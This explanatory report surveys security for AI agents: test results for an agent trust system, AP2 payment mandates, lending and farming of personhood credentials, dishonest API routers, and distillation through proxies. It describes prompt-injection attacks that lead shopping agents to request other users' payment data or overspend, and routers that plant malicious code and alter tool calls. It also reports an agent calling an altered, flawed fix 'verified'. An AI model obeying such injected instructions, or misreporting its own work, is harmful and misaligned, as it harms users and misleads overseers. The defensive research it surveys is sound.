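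| Unverifiable certificate | Blocks it | 53% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Blocks it | 37% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Blocks it | 54% | 100% |
| Certificate from the wrong organisation | Blocks it | 75% | 100% |
| Substituted model | Blocks it | 0% | 100% |
| Tampered tool | Blocks it | 79% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | Blocks it | 27% | 100% |
| Repeated transaction | Blocks some attempts | 15% | 75% |
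| Unauthorised change requested by a partner | Blocks some attempts | 15% | 71% |
| Bulk export by an insider | Blocks some attempts | 96% | 81% |
| Combining private data from two offices | Only logs it | 31% | 32% |
| Agent told to override its role | Does not address it | 44% | 67% |
| Instructions hidden in data | Does not address it | 51% | 52% |

Overall, the share of attempts stopped rose from 43% to 84%. The researchers treat swings of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise, so the apparent changes for bulk exports and for agents told to override their role mean little. Ordinary tasks succeeded 91% of the time without ATI and 92% with it. Its checks added about 174 microseconds per request.

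Four of the five judges were also models under test, so the judging was not fully independent. For the last two certificate attacks and the altered prompt, the researchers tested only two setups, one without ATI and one with the check meant to stop the attack, and inferred the other results. On the 11 attacks they tested in full, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

ATI's threat model includes replay but not relay attacks, and the tests do not show how it would handle either on a real network. The simulation ran as a single process, so signatures never travelled between machines. The "replay" test resubmitted an approval that the organisation had already processed, rather than a captured signature. The researchers also did not test their claim that a copied certificate is useless without its private key.

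A released version of ATI lets an organisation check which model, tools and prompt a calling agent is using. The check relies on a report from the caller's own machine, which an attacker who controls that machine can falsify. The attack tests used the simulation rather than this version.

### What AP2 signs for a purchase

Knowing an agent's identity and general permissions may not be enough to tell which purchase its user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, signed authorisations tied to a transaction. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

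The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. Otherwise they approve limits in advance, in what AP2 calls open mandates, and the agent later signs closed mandates for a particular purchase. In the second mode, the Lisbon booking would work like this:

1. The traveller approves the limits on a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code instead of a language model. The open mandates contain these limits and the agent's public key.
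2. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs a checkout that states exactly what it is selling and at what price.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the airline's signed checkout.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The airline compares the hash with the checkout it signed and checks the booking against the traveller's limits. Its payment processor confirms that the payment credential is for this checkout.

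Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, explain that the two closed mandates carry the same hash under different names:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed checkout)

An attacker cannot use the payment mandate for a different purchase, because the hashes would not match. The open mandates work like sender-constrained tokens, in that a thief who copied them would also need the agent's private key to sign closed mandates under them.

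| Document | Who signs it | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user, or a trusted agent provider | The user's limits and the agent's key |
| Checkout | The merchant | The goods and the price |
| Closed mandates, user present | The user, or a trusted agent provider | Approval of this purchase and payment |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent | A purchase and payment under the user's limits |

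A trusted agent provider is a company whose signature merchants accept in place of the user's. If the travel company signs the open mandates, the airline has cryptographic proof of the company's approval but must rely on the company's claim that the traveller agreed.

Someone also has to stop an agent from using one set of limits for several purchases. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it cannot rely on the agent to follow this rule. Aviv and colleagues therefore say that the companies checking the mandates must reject repeated closed mandates and allow an open mandate to be reused only if its limits permit this.

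*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that act for a company. The protocol checks an agent's authority against the same company record that covers human employees, then reserves the purchase amount against the agent's spending limits before issuing a single-use credential. Two simultaneous purchases therefore cannot both use the last of the budget.

AP2's specification does not yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent. If the travel company's agent used a specialist to make the booking, the specialist's key would not match the one in the traveller's open mandate.

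Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead has the agent sign its web requests, as in Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes additional checks that the nonce is new and that a tag in the signature correctly shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

### When a seller misleads the genuine agent

A mandate records what the agent decided to buy but not what influenced the decision. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested what happens when a dishonest seller misleads an honest shopping agent. The agent asks the sellers' agents for offers and receives product descriptions that the sellers write themselves. The study used this exchange for three attacks:

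- An instruction in the seller's text led the agent to request another user's saved payment methods in 90% of attempts.
- Other instructions led it to assemble an order that differed from what the user had seen, in 56% of attempts.
- A claim about stock or a product's lineage, with no instruction in it, led it to choose a more expensive product in 73.3% of attempts.

These rates are for the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The third attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies. Models can therefore learn to resist it, but Louck and colleagues found that a model's vendor, price and general ability did not predict whether it would. Resistance also varied in ATI's tests, where two models never stopped the instructions hidden in data and another stopped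 them 93% of the time.

AP2's designers expect such attacks. Its security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible", and the protocol relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. But those limits help only if someone sets them, and Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present created mandates with none. The request for saved payment methods also happens before there is an order, so no mandate covers it.

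Their defence, A-VIP, uses code outside the model to tie each request for payment details to the current user's session, so the agent cannot request anyone else's. It also compares every item in the order with the seller's listing. These checks blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any honest purchases. In the third attack, the order matches the listing, so A-VIP's only protection is to prompt the user to confirm any spending they have not already authorised.

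A stated budget makes some of these questions unnecessary, but it does not ensure that the agent chooses well. If the limit is €300, a seller could still steer the agent from a €180 ticket to a €290 one.

Aviv and colleagues also conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's wishes. They identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

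The misled shopping agent resembles the diner in mafia fraud, although Louck and colleagues do not make this comparison. Both are honest and unaware of the attack, and the attacker never learns their keys. Their answers pass every cryptographic check but still lead to a purchase that the payer did not want.

The comparison fails because the seller does not relay anything. The diner unknowingly answers a jeweller across town, whereas the shopping agent has correctly identified the seller and signs the order it intends to sign. The seller has changed the agent's reasons for placing that order. Timing the reply would reveal no extra delay, and channel binding would show the same connection at both ends.

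Mafia fraud also assumes an honest verifier, who would reject the answer if they could tell it came from the wrong person. In AP2 the merchant verifies the checkout mandate, but here the merchant may also be the attacker, and would then have no reason to reject a valid order for its more expensive product.

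## Lent and rented proofs of personhood

A delegation credential identifies the person or company behind an agent, which is more than many services need to know. A forum or a ticket seller may only want to be sure that each account has a real person behind it and that no one person has a thousand accounts. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a credential for this purpose, which lets its holder show that she is a person without revealing who she is. The proposal assumed that AI systems could not pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

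Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and uses expiry dates or regular checks on the holder to limit its use by anyone else. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. Adler and colleagues sketch one way to achieve this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government. The issuer uses an identity document, a biometric scan or other people's vouching to check that she has not enrolled before.
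2. She creates a key pair and adds the public key to the issuer's list.
3. To open an account, she gives the service a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that she holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list.
4. She also sends a nullifier, a number computed from her credential and the service's identity. It is the same whenever she returns to that service but different everywhere else. The service can therefore refuse her a second account without learning what she does elsewhere.

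Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one would have too much power over who can take part online. But a service that accepts three issuers may end up with three accounts from the same person.

### World and human-backed agents

The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which enrols people by scanning their irises. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By March 2026 it had verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries, according to *World ID's Agent Kit offers proof of human backing for AI bots* (2026). Proof of Humanity, another system, had about 17,000 members in 2022. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether any of these systems met their requirements. They disclosed that the company that developed World was co-founded by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, where Adler and Hitzig worked.

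In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets a person with a World ID authorise an agent to prove that a human backs it. When a website asks for proof, the agent presents a zero-knowledge proof derived from its owner's World ID. Particle.news' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare’s x402 for Human‑Verified AI Agents* reports that developers can tie many agents to one person. A website could then allow one free trial per person, however many agents that person runs. In Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, an executive at World's developer compares this to giving an agent "power of attorney".

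World has since opened AgentKit to individuals. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, a user needs a verified World ID, World's app and a supported agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which she links using an API key. If this key is a bearer token, as most API keys are, she can lend her proof of personhood by giving someone a copy of the key.

### Credential farms

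Adler and colleagues expect people to sell or lend their credentials. Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, but programs have long sent them to human workers who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. If a service did not limit how many accounts each credential could verify, people would verify accounts and hand them to AI systems. Adler and colleagues call these operations "authentication farms" and warn that they could eventually make the credential useless as a sign of a real person. They also expect theft and illicit purchases. One estimate they cite put the underground market for registering accounts at $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year in 2022.

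Oskar van Deventer (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, raised the same problem on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, three days after a co-author had announced the paper there. He described a personhood credential (PHC) "farm", in which colluding people continuously authenticate for a malicious AI. He asked whether a limit such as two uses an hour and ten a day would help, and how anyone could enforce it.

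In reply, Onofri (2024) distinguished issuing a credential from presenting it. A visit to a police station can establish that the right person receives the credential, but not who uses it afterwards. He compared this to a criminal case in which investigators can show that a computer was used for a crime but still have to prove who was sitting at it.

Proof lending is a problem for every kind of digital credential. *Trust paradox rebuttal*, a reply to a 2019 article by Arnold and Longley written by Daniel Hardman, who worked on anonymous credentials at Evernym, gives an example. Bob wants to pass as over 18, so he sends the website's request to Alice, who is willing to help. She signs a proof of her own age that includes the website's nonce, and Bob passes it on. The proof is true of Alice, but it gives Bob access. Arnold and Longley had presented this as a weakness of zero-knowledge credentials,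 but Hardman replies that the website could not detect it with ordinary signatures either.

In distance bounding, lending a proof of personhood would be terrorist fraud, where a willing prover helps an accomplice pass a check without revealing his long-term secret. Neither van Deventer nor Adler and colleagues make this comparison. The borrower of a personhood credential may gain more than the accomplice, who passes only one check, because an account that the lender verifies in a minute may run for months without her.

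The limit on credentials makes a farm harder to run. One CAPTCHA worker can solve puzzles for any number of bots, but a credential holder can verify only one account at each service. To control 10,000 accounts on a forum that accepts a single issuer, a farm needs 10,000 lenders. Adler and colleagues argue that this scarcity would raise the price, since a seller gives up the only credential she has from that issuer. But she loses little by selling her place on a forum she never uses. She could also sell her place at a hundred other services without any of them noticing, because her pseudonyms are unlinkable.

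### Checking the holder again

Repeated authentication works well against theft because the thief eventually faces a check that only the holder can pass, but a willing lender can pass each check herself. This takes little of her time, since she has only a few credentials to look after. But repeated checks turn a single sale into a continuing arrangement, in which she can change her mind or ask for more money.

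Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to recheck holders without compromising their privacy, and suggest that some issuers may find it easier to let credentials expire quickly. A dishonest service could also use a fake recheck to trick people into uploading their identity documents. Frequent checks would especially burden people who are less comfortable with technology, including many older people.

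An issuer can make a credential harder to copy by tying it to a key inside the holder's phone, as Google has proposed. Matthew Green objects in *Anonymous credentials* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the security chips in cheap phones are often poor. If an attacker extracts a credential from one of these phones, he can make unlimited copies, and anonymity prevents websites from noticing that they all come from the same person. Someone who lends out her credential doesn't need to break her phone's security, because she can unlock the phone and approve each request herself, or leave it with a phone farm.

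Biometric checks require the lender to be present. Burt (2026) reports in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new tools for banks include liveness checks, which test for a live person. Hardman notes that a good liveness check would prevent Alice from leaving a program to answer on her behalf, but it would not stop van Deventer's farm, where the people are present and cooperating. A remote check may not even establish that a person is present. Joe Andrieu, another member of the W3C list, argues in a message quoted by Hardman (2024) that AI can already fake liveness better than existing systems can detect it.

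Biometrics also raise the strongest privacy objections. Arnold and Longley dismissed them because they conflict with the aim of collecting as little data as possible. Hardman proposes that a separate company compare a fresh scan with the holder's stored one and report only whether they match. The website then sees no biometric data, and the company does not learn which credential is involved. But the company still handles the scan, and the holder has to trust it to do so properly. Adler and colleagues report that many civil liberties groups oppose biometric systems, and that several jurisdictions have investigated or restricted Worldcoin, although some have since lifted their bans.

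### Limits on use

Green describes a method that would answer van Deventer's question about enforcing a daily limit. The holder's credential contains a secret key K, which even the issuer doesn't know. For each use, her software computes a serial number

SN = PRF(K, date ‖ i), with 0 ≤ i < N

where PRF is a pseudorandom function, ‖ joins two values together, i counts the day's uses and N is the limit. She sends SN with a zero-knowledge proof that she computed it correctly from the key in her credential and that i is within range. If N is 10, an eleventh use has to repeat an earlier serial number, and the service rejects it. The serial numbers look random, so they don't reveal which uses came from the same person. Replacing the date with the hour gives an hourly limit. To enforce one limit across many services, however, the services must check serial numbers against a shared list.

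Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) applies similar limits to agents. The aim is to let a website restrict a single user of an AI platform. Web Bot Auth could in principle identify each user, but Cloudflare considered that an unacceptable privacy risk. With a scheme called Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a traveller's agent could make three requests to an airline as follows:

1. The traveller logs in to the AI platform that runs her agent. The platform vouches for her to the issuer and is responsible for keeping each user within the limit.
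2. The issuer signs a credential containing a counter, set to 3, and a random nullifier that the issuer cannot see.
3. With its first request, the agent reveals the nullifier. It also proves in zero knowledge that the credential is valid and that the counter is above zero. The airline does not see the counter itself, because an unusual value would help it recognise the traveller later.
4. The airline checks that the nullifier is new. It then issues a replacement credential with a fresh hidden nullifier and a counter of 2.
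5. After the third request the counter reaches 0, and the agent can no longer produce the proof.

An agent using ACT has to make its requests one at a time, since each depends on the credential returned by the last. Another scheme, Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials (ARC), allows simultaneous requests, up to a fixed number at each website. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 of the fastest single-use tokens. But checking each ARC use took 0.74 milliseconds, compared with 0.057 for a token. Over all 1,000 uses, ARC takes about 741 milliseconds of server time and the tokens about 156.

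In both schemes, the website must also share a secret key with the issuer, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at websites behind Cloudflare. This would give one company considerable control over which agents can use the credential and where. Cloudflare hopes other cryptographic methods will remove this restriction.

Usage limits cap how much each person can lend but don't prevent lending. With van Deventer's figure of ten uses a day, a farm of 1,000 lenders could make 10,000 requests a day. A lender who normally needs only two of her ten uses can rent out the other eight without running out herself. A lower limit would leave fewer uses to rent, but it would also hinder honest people who use the service heavily. ARC's limit applies separately at each website, so a borrowed credential with a limit of 100 could support 5,000 requests across 50 websites.

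Cloudflare's limit also applies per AI platform account rather than per person, so someone with accounts on five platforms gets five allowances unless the platforms check personhood at sign-up.

ACT limits abuse by a borrower better than ARC does. With ACT, a website can deduct extra credits for suspicious requests, which uses up the lender's allowance at that site, or decline to return a credential, which ends it. ARC credentials cannot be revoked on their own, although Cloudflare suggests ways to combine them with other tokens.

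### Making a shared credential expensive

Another approach makes lending dangerous for the lender. In 2001, the cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed an anonymous credential system with all-or-nothing sharing, in which a user who lends a friend one credential lets the friend use all of them. The system encrypts the user's secrets under one another, so anyone who obtains one can decrypt the rest. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also considered tying credentials to a valuable key from outside the system, such as one that controls a bank account.

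Hardman suggests that the holder deposit a bond with an escrow service, where anyone who can produce her secret may claim it. A borrower who receives the secret then has a reason to take the money, which deters lending without anyone having to look for lenders. Hardman concedes that a holder could still lend to a sister she trusts completely.

These deterrents work only if lending means handing over the secret. Some distance-bounding protocols have a similar deterrent, though Hardman does not make this comparison. It depends on time limits too short for a distant prover to supply each reply himself. Websites do not time visitors so strictly, so Alice can keep her secret on her own phone and answer each request as it arrives. The borrower never gets anything that would unlock her other credentials or her bond.

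All-or-nothing sharing also makes theft worse, since a thief who extracts one secret gets everything. A bond excludes people who can't afford the deposit. In another of Hardman's designs, the holder instead deposits the key to an encrypted copy of her name and phone number. The escrow service releases the key if she abuses the service she is using. This could expose a lender even if she never shared her secret, but her anonymity depends on the escrow service and on what counts as proof of abuse. Arnold and Longley objected that both sides would have to trust an additional party.

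### Which lending to forbid

A rule against all lending would also forbid human-backed agents, because a person who authorises an agent lends it her proof of personhood. Adler and colleagues count support for such agents among the credential's main benefits. On a marketplace, for example, the credential could show that a buyer's agent represents a real person, and that several bidders are agents of the same person. If an agent causes harm and its owner does nothing, the marketplace can suspend the owner's credential.

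Adler and colleagues recognise that some services will want to forbid delegation. A dating app, for example, might not want its verified members to leave their conversations to an AI. The app would struggle to detect this if a member verified her account herself and handed it over later. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, but the app would then have to monitor every member's behaviour, even though it adopted the credential partly to protect their privacy.

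Members of the W3C list disagreed about whether services should make such rules. Adrian Gropper argued that it is no company's business whether he delegates a task to his spouse or to a bot, as long as he remains legally accountable. Andrieu thought services should ask who is liable instead of whether a human is present, and require a signed statement accepting responsibility. Hardman agreed that this might be enough for transactions, but he didn't think it was enough for relationships. He gave the example of a therapist who goes on holiday and secretly leaves an AI to counsel patients. The therapist would be responsible, but Hardman thought the patients would be wronged even if they never found out.

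Accountability is also difficult to combine with anonymity. Adler and colleagues point out that someone harmed by an agent can sue its owner only if they can identify her, and a personhood credential alone does not identify the owner. The main penalty is then suspension, which a person has little reason to fear if she has rented out her credential for a marketplace she never uses.

A farm could also present every rental as delegation. The lender would authorise the renter's agent just as she would authorise her own, and the website would receive an equally valid proof. A narrower grant, such as the delegation credential proposed by South and colleagues, could name the agent and limit its actions, but a willing lender can write the grant to suit the renter. Rental differs from delegation in whose instructions the agent follows and who pays whom, and neither appears in the proof.

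A service can more easily limit how many agents each person may back and suspend anyone whose agent breaks the rules. That may be enough for a forum that wants to stop one campaign from posing as 10,000 people, because the campaign would have to find and pay 10,000 lenders. A dating app that promises its members they are talking to a human needs more, because a single rented account can deceive someone.

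## Intermediaries between agents and model providers

When someone rents a proof of personhood, the website cannot tell who is using the account. A similar uncertainty arises in the connection between an agent and the language model that directs it.

The agent's program usually runs on the user's computer or a company's server, while the model runs on the machines of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The program sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with text and tool calls, which are structured instructions such as "run this command" or "book this flight", and the program carries them out.

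Many agents send this traffic through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. Routers manage API keys in one place and spread the load, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains. They also combine the billing and let an agent switch providers without new software. Some charge less than the provider or sell access in countries where the provider does not. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 25 popular applications that could use a router, and 23 let users set one up. They drew the sample from the most-used applications on OpenRouter, itself a router, so it probably overstates how common this option is.

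The agent has one encrypted connection to the router, and the router has another to the provider. The router handles all the traffic as readable text, including prompts, files and any passwords they contain. It doesn't have to break any encryption, because the user chose to send the traffic there. Some researchers call these services relays, but forwarding messages with the user's consent is not a relay attack.

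A router that can read the traffic can also change it. Suppose the travel company's shopping agent asks a model to choose a flight, and the model returns a tool call to book a ticket for €180. If a dishonest router changes the ticket to one that costs €290, the agent will book that one and sign the booking with the company's genuine key, so the airline's checks will all pass.

### Misconduct by routers

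In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Two routers used triggers to evade detection, so a short test could miss them. The researchers also planted login details for Amazon's cloud in their traffic, and 17 routers accessed them. One router used a private key belonging to the researchers to take cryptocurrency.

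Most of the 428 routers did none of this, but they can still expose their users if they depend on a leaked key or a poorly secured router further along the chain. To test this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys, which attracted 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already running autonomously.

Agents had no reliable way to detect whether an intermediary had changed a model's response. Crosley (2026) reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that Liu and colleagues found that no major provider signed its tool calls and that none of the four agent frameworks they tested checked responses for changes.

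### Altered code that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues studied how much hidden damage a dishonest router could do. In their threat model, the router can read and replace any message in either direction, as long as the replacement has a valid format. They left out actions that a developer would notice, such as destructive commands. They tested five models on their own copy of new-api, a widely used open-source router.

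In the main experiment, a model fixes a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites, and the router alters the fix to add a security flaw. Public tests check whether the program works, and a hidden test checks for the flaw. In one case, a single altered line stopped a web page from neutralising untrusted text, which would let an attacker plant a script in the page. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applied the change, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported that the fix was verified. This happened with all five models.

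Overall, 69% of the altered Django fixes failed the hidden security test, compared with 10.5% of unaltered ones. Only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed the public tests, so in at least a quarter of the successful attacks a developer would have seen a public test fail, although Luo and colleagues describe these as cases in which the public tests still passed. The effect was harder to see on APPS, a set of programming exercises, where 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness.

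The problem extends beyond code. On the Agent Security Bench, which tests agents in ten roles, the router redirected the agent in 89.1% of tests, while instructions planted in the prompt succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Planted instructions work only if the model follows them, whereas the router makes its change after the model has finished.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives no protection against the router. Software that inspects responses on the agent's side gave little protection. With false alarms limited to 5%, the best detector caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes. The altered code was valid and plausible, and the detectors had no way to check where it came from.

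### Substituted models

A router's operator can also cheat customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one they chose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, bypass regional restrictions and do not disclose how they reach the provider. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers.

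Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models from each of three services by comparing their answers with the fingerprints, or typical answer patterns, of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the check and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the three services. A fingerprint can support a suspicion that a service has substituted another model, but it cannot prove it. They do not extend their findings to the other 14 services.

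More recently, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 routers that sell GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. For each model, it used 25 questions that the model usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. It then compared each router's accuracy with that of the official service.

The comparison flagged seven of the ten routers that charged less than the provider, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few routers, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst router correctly answered 41% of the Claude questions, while the official service answered all of them correctly. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine flagged routers failed again and two others failed for the first time.

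These results do not show which model answered, because a router may have added instructions that made the genuine model perform worse. The test can also miss a substitution if the cheaper model is closely related to the genuine one. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time, but it always did when Luna supplied every answer.

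Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. Their requests were separate and harmless and might not have triggered an attack, so this result does not contradict that of Liu and colleagues, whose traffic included credentials. Wu and colleagues also found that four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls that the requests had forbidden. One router returned 24 of them, and none of the routers returned any in the second round.

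Five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. Tokens are the pieces of text that providers charge for. Wu and colleagues could compare the charges with the account balance at only one of the five, and that router billed for the extra tokens. The router may have added hidden instructions to each request or counted tokens differently.

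### Responses signed by the provider

Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign its tool calls before they reach the router. Their design, sign-c, follows the example of DKIM, which lets a mail server check that an email came from the domain it names even if other servers have forwarded it. It works in four steps:

1. A small program beside the agent, called a shim, signs the request and sends it through the router.
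2. A gateway at the provider checks the signature and passes the request to the model.
3. The gateway signs the model's tool calls, together with a hash of the request.
4. The shim checks the signature and lets the agent act only if everything matches.

The gateway signs the following data:

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here s is the session, t is the conversation turn, q is the request, and c contains the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. H is a hash function. The function κ puts its input into a standard form, because a signature over the exact bytes would fail if an honest router reordered fields or changed the spacing.

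If the router changes the €180 booking to €290, the hash of the tool calls no longer matches. The session and turn prevent the router from reusing an old response. The request hash prevents it from altering the agent's question and returning the model's genuine answer to the altered version.

A router's operator might also remove the signature and claim that the provider does not sign. The shim therefore must already have a list of which providers sign and which keys they use. It can get the list directly from the providers, or the list can be bundled with the shim. Bundling is safe only if the user gets the shim from someone other than the router's operator.

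In tests, sign-c blocked every altered response and accepted all 694 legitimate responses to a set of agent tasks. It added a median of 3 milliseconds to requests that took the model about 18 seconds. The tests covered changes in field order and spacing, but not responses that arrive in pieces or that a router translates from one provider's format to another's. The researchers ran the signing gateway on their own router, so the tests do not show how it would work inside a provider's systems.

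The signature does not cover ordinary text, so a router could still change an explanation that a person reads. The signature would expose a router that sent the request to a different provider, because that provider's key would not match. But it might not expose a switch to a cheaper model from the same provider, because the signed response leaves out the fields that identify the model. The provider could address this by signing with a different key for each model.

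### Routers sealed in a trusted execution environment

Users and router operators cannot make providers sign their responses, so Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, designed a defence that requires no changes from providers. Their router, AEGIS, handles readable text only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), in this case an Amazon Nitro Enclave. The operator's ordinary server, the host, still manages accounts, billing and scheduling.

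1. The operator publishes the code for the TEE and records each release in a public log. The user, or the user's coding agent, reviews the code, rebuilds it and stores the resulting measurement.
2. At the start of a session, a small program on the user's machine sends a nonce. The TEE returns attestation evidence containing the nonce and a hash of its TLS certificate.
3. The user's program checks the evidence against the stored measurement and the certificate. Only then does it send the prompt.
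4. The host chooses a provider and an account but never sees the prompt. The TEE looks up the provider's address in a list that is part of the measured code, so the host cannot redirect the text elsewhere.
5. The TEE forwards the request and the response without changing their content, and tells the host how many tokens to bill.

The order matters because some earlier sealed routers let the client check the evidence only after sending the prompt, so a router that failed the check already had the text.

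Xie and colleagues tried the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described, and all four worked on an ordinary router but failed on AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary router running the same forwarding code, so the protection itself accounted for 2 milliseconds. Large requests take longer because the TEE has to encrypt and move more data, and a 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds. Opening a session added another 12 milliseconds.

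The forwarding code is only 851 lines long, so reviewing it is practical. As a test, the researchers planted ten violations of its security rules. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The researchers see this as evidence that agents can help with a review, but not as proof that a review would find every flaw.

Users of AEGIS still have to trust the code review, the TEE's hardware and the authorities that issue the provider's certificates. As in several designs for attested TLS, the protection also fails if the TEE's private key leaks.

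The host can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can use these to work out the length of each token in a streamed response and reconstruct some of the text. Padding the messages inside the TEE would hide their sizes, but AEGIS does not do this yet.

### Which party has to change

| | sign-c | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who must change | The provider and the user | The router's operator and the user |
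| What the user can check | The provider issued these tool calls in reply to this request | The router runs code that forwards text unchanged |
| Can the operator read the text? | Yes, unless the provider and user also encrypt it | No, but it sees sizes, timing and usage |
| Honest functions it blocks | Editing tool calls and reusing stored responses | Translating formats, masking private data and any other editing |

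sign-c suits a user whose provider is willing to sign but whose router will not cooperate. The router can still choose between providers, balance the load and tidy the format. It can no longer edit a tool call for a good reason, as a company's gateway might do to make a risky command safer, although it can refuse to forward the command. Nor can it save money by answering from a store of earlier responses, because the session and turn would be wrong.

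AEGIS suits an operator that wants to prove its honesty to customers when the provider will not make changes. AEGIS can still choose accounts and retry failed requests, but it cannot translate between providers' formats, so an agent written for one format cannot use it to reach a provider that requires another. It also cannot replace names and other private details in a prompt, as some routers do, because it forwards the prompt unchanged.

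Neither design would resolve the billing discrepancies that Wu and colleagues found, because sign-c leaves the token counts unsigned and AEGIS reports them to a host that can alter its own records.

### What the provider knows about its users

When a request arrives through a router, the provider may see only the router's account and network address. It cannot tell who sent the request unless the router passes on that information.

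This matters to providers that restrict who may use their models, such as Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It alleged that they used the exchanges for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

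Anthropic said the companies had gained access through commercial proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic attributed the activity to the three companies with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

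In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they claimed that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to its use on this scale and in breach of the providers' terms. China's foreign ministry rejected the claims (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

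Anthropic says it looks for patterns across accounts. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic also looks for prompts designed to extract the model's step-by-step reasoning, and shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It has tightened identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had used most often. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the US advisory recommends similar monitoring, including checks for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage.

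These methods can detect a large campaign but are much less useful for identifying one person who sends a few ordinary questions through a proxy. They may also raise suspicions about honest routers, which pool requests from many customers. Closing a router's account cuts off all of its customers.

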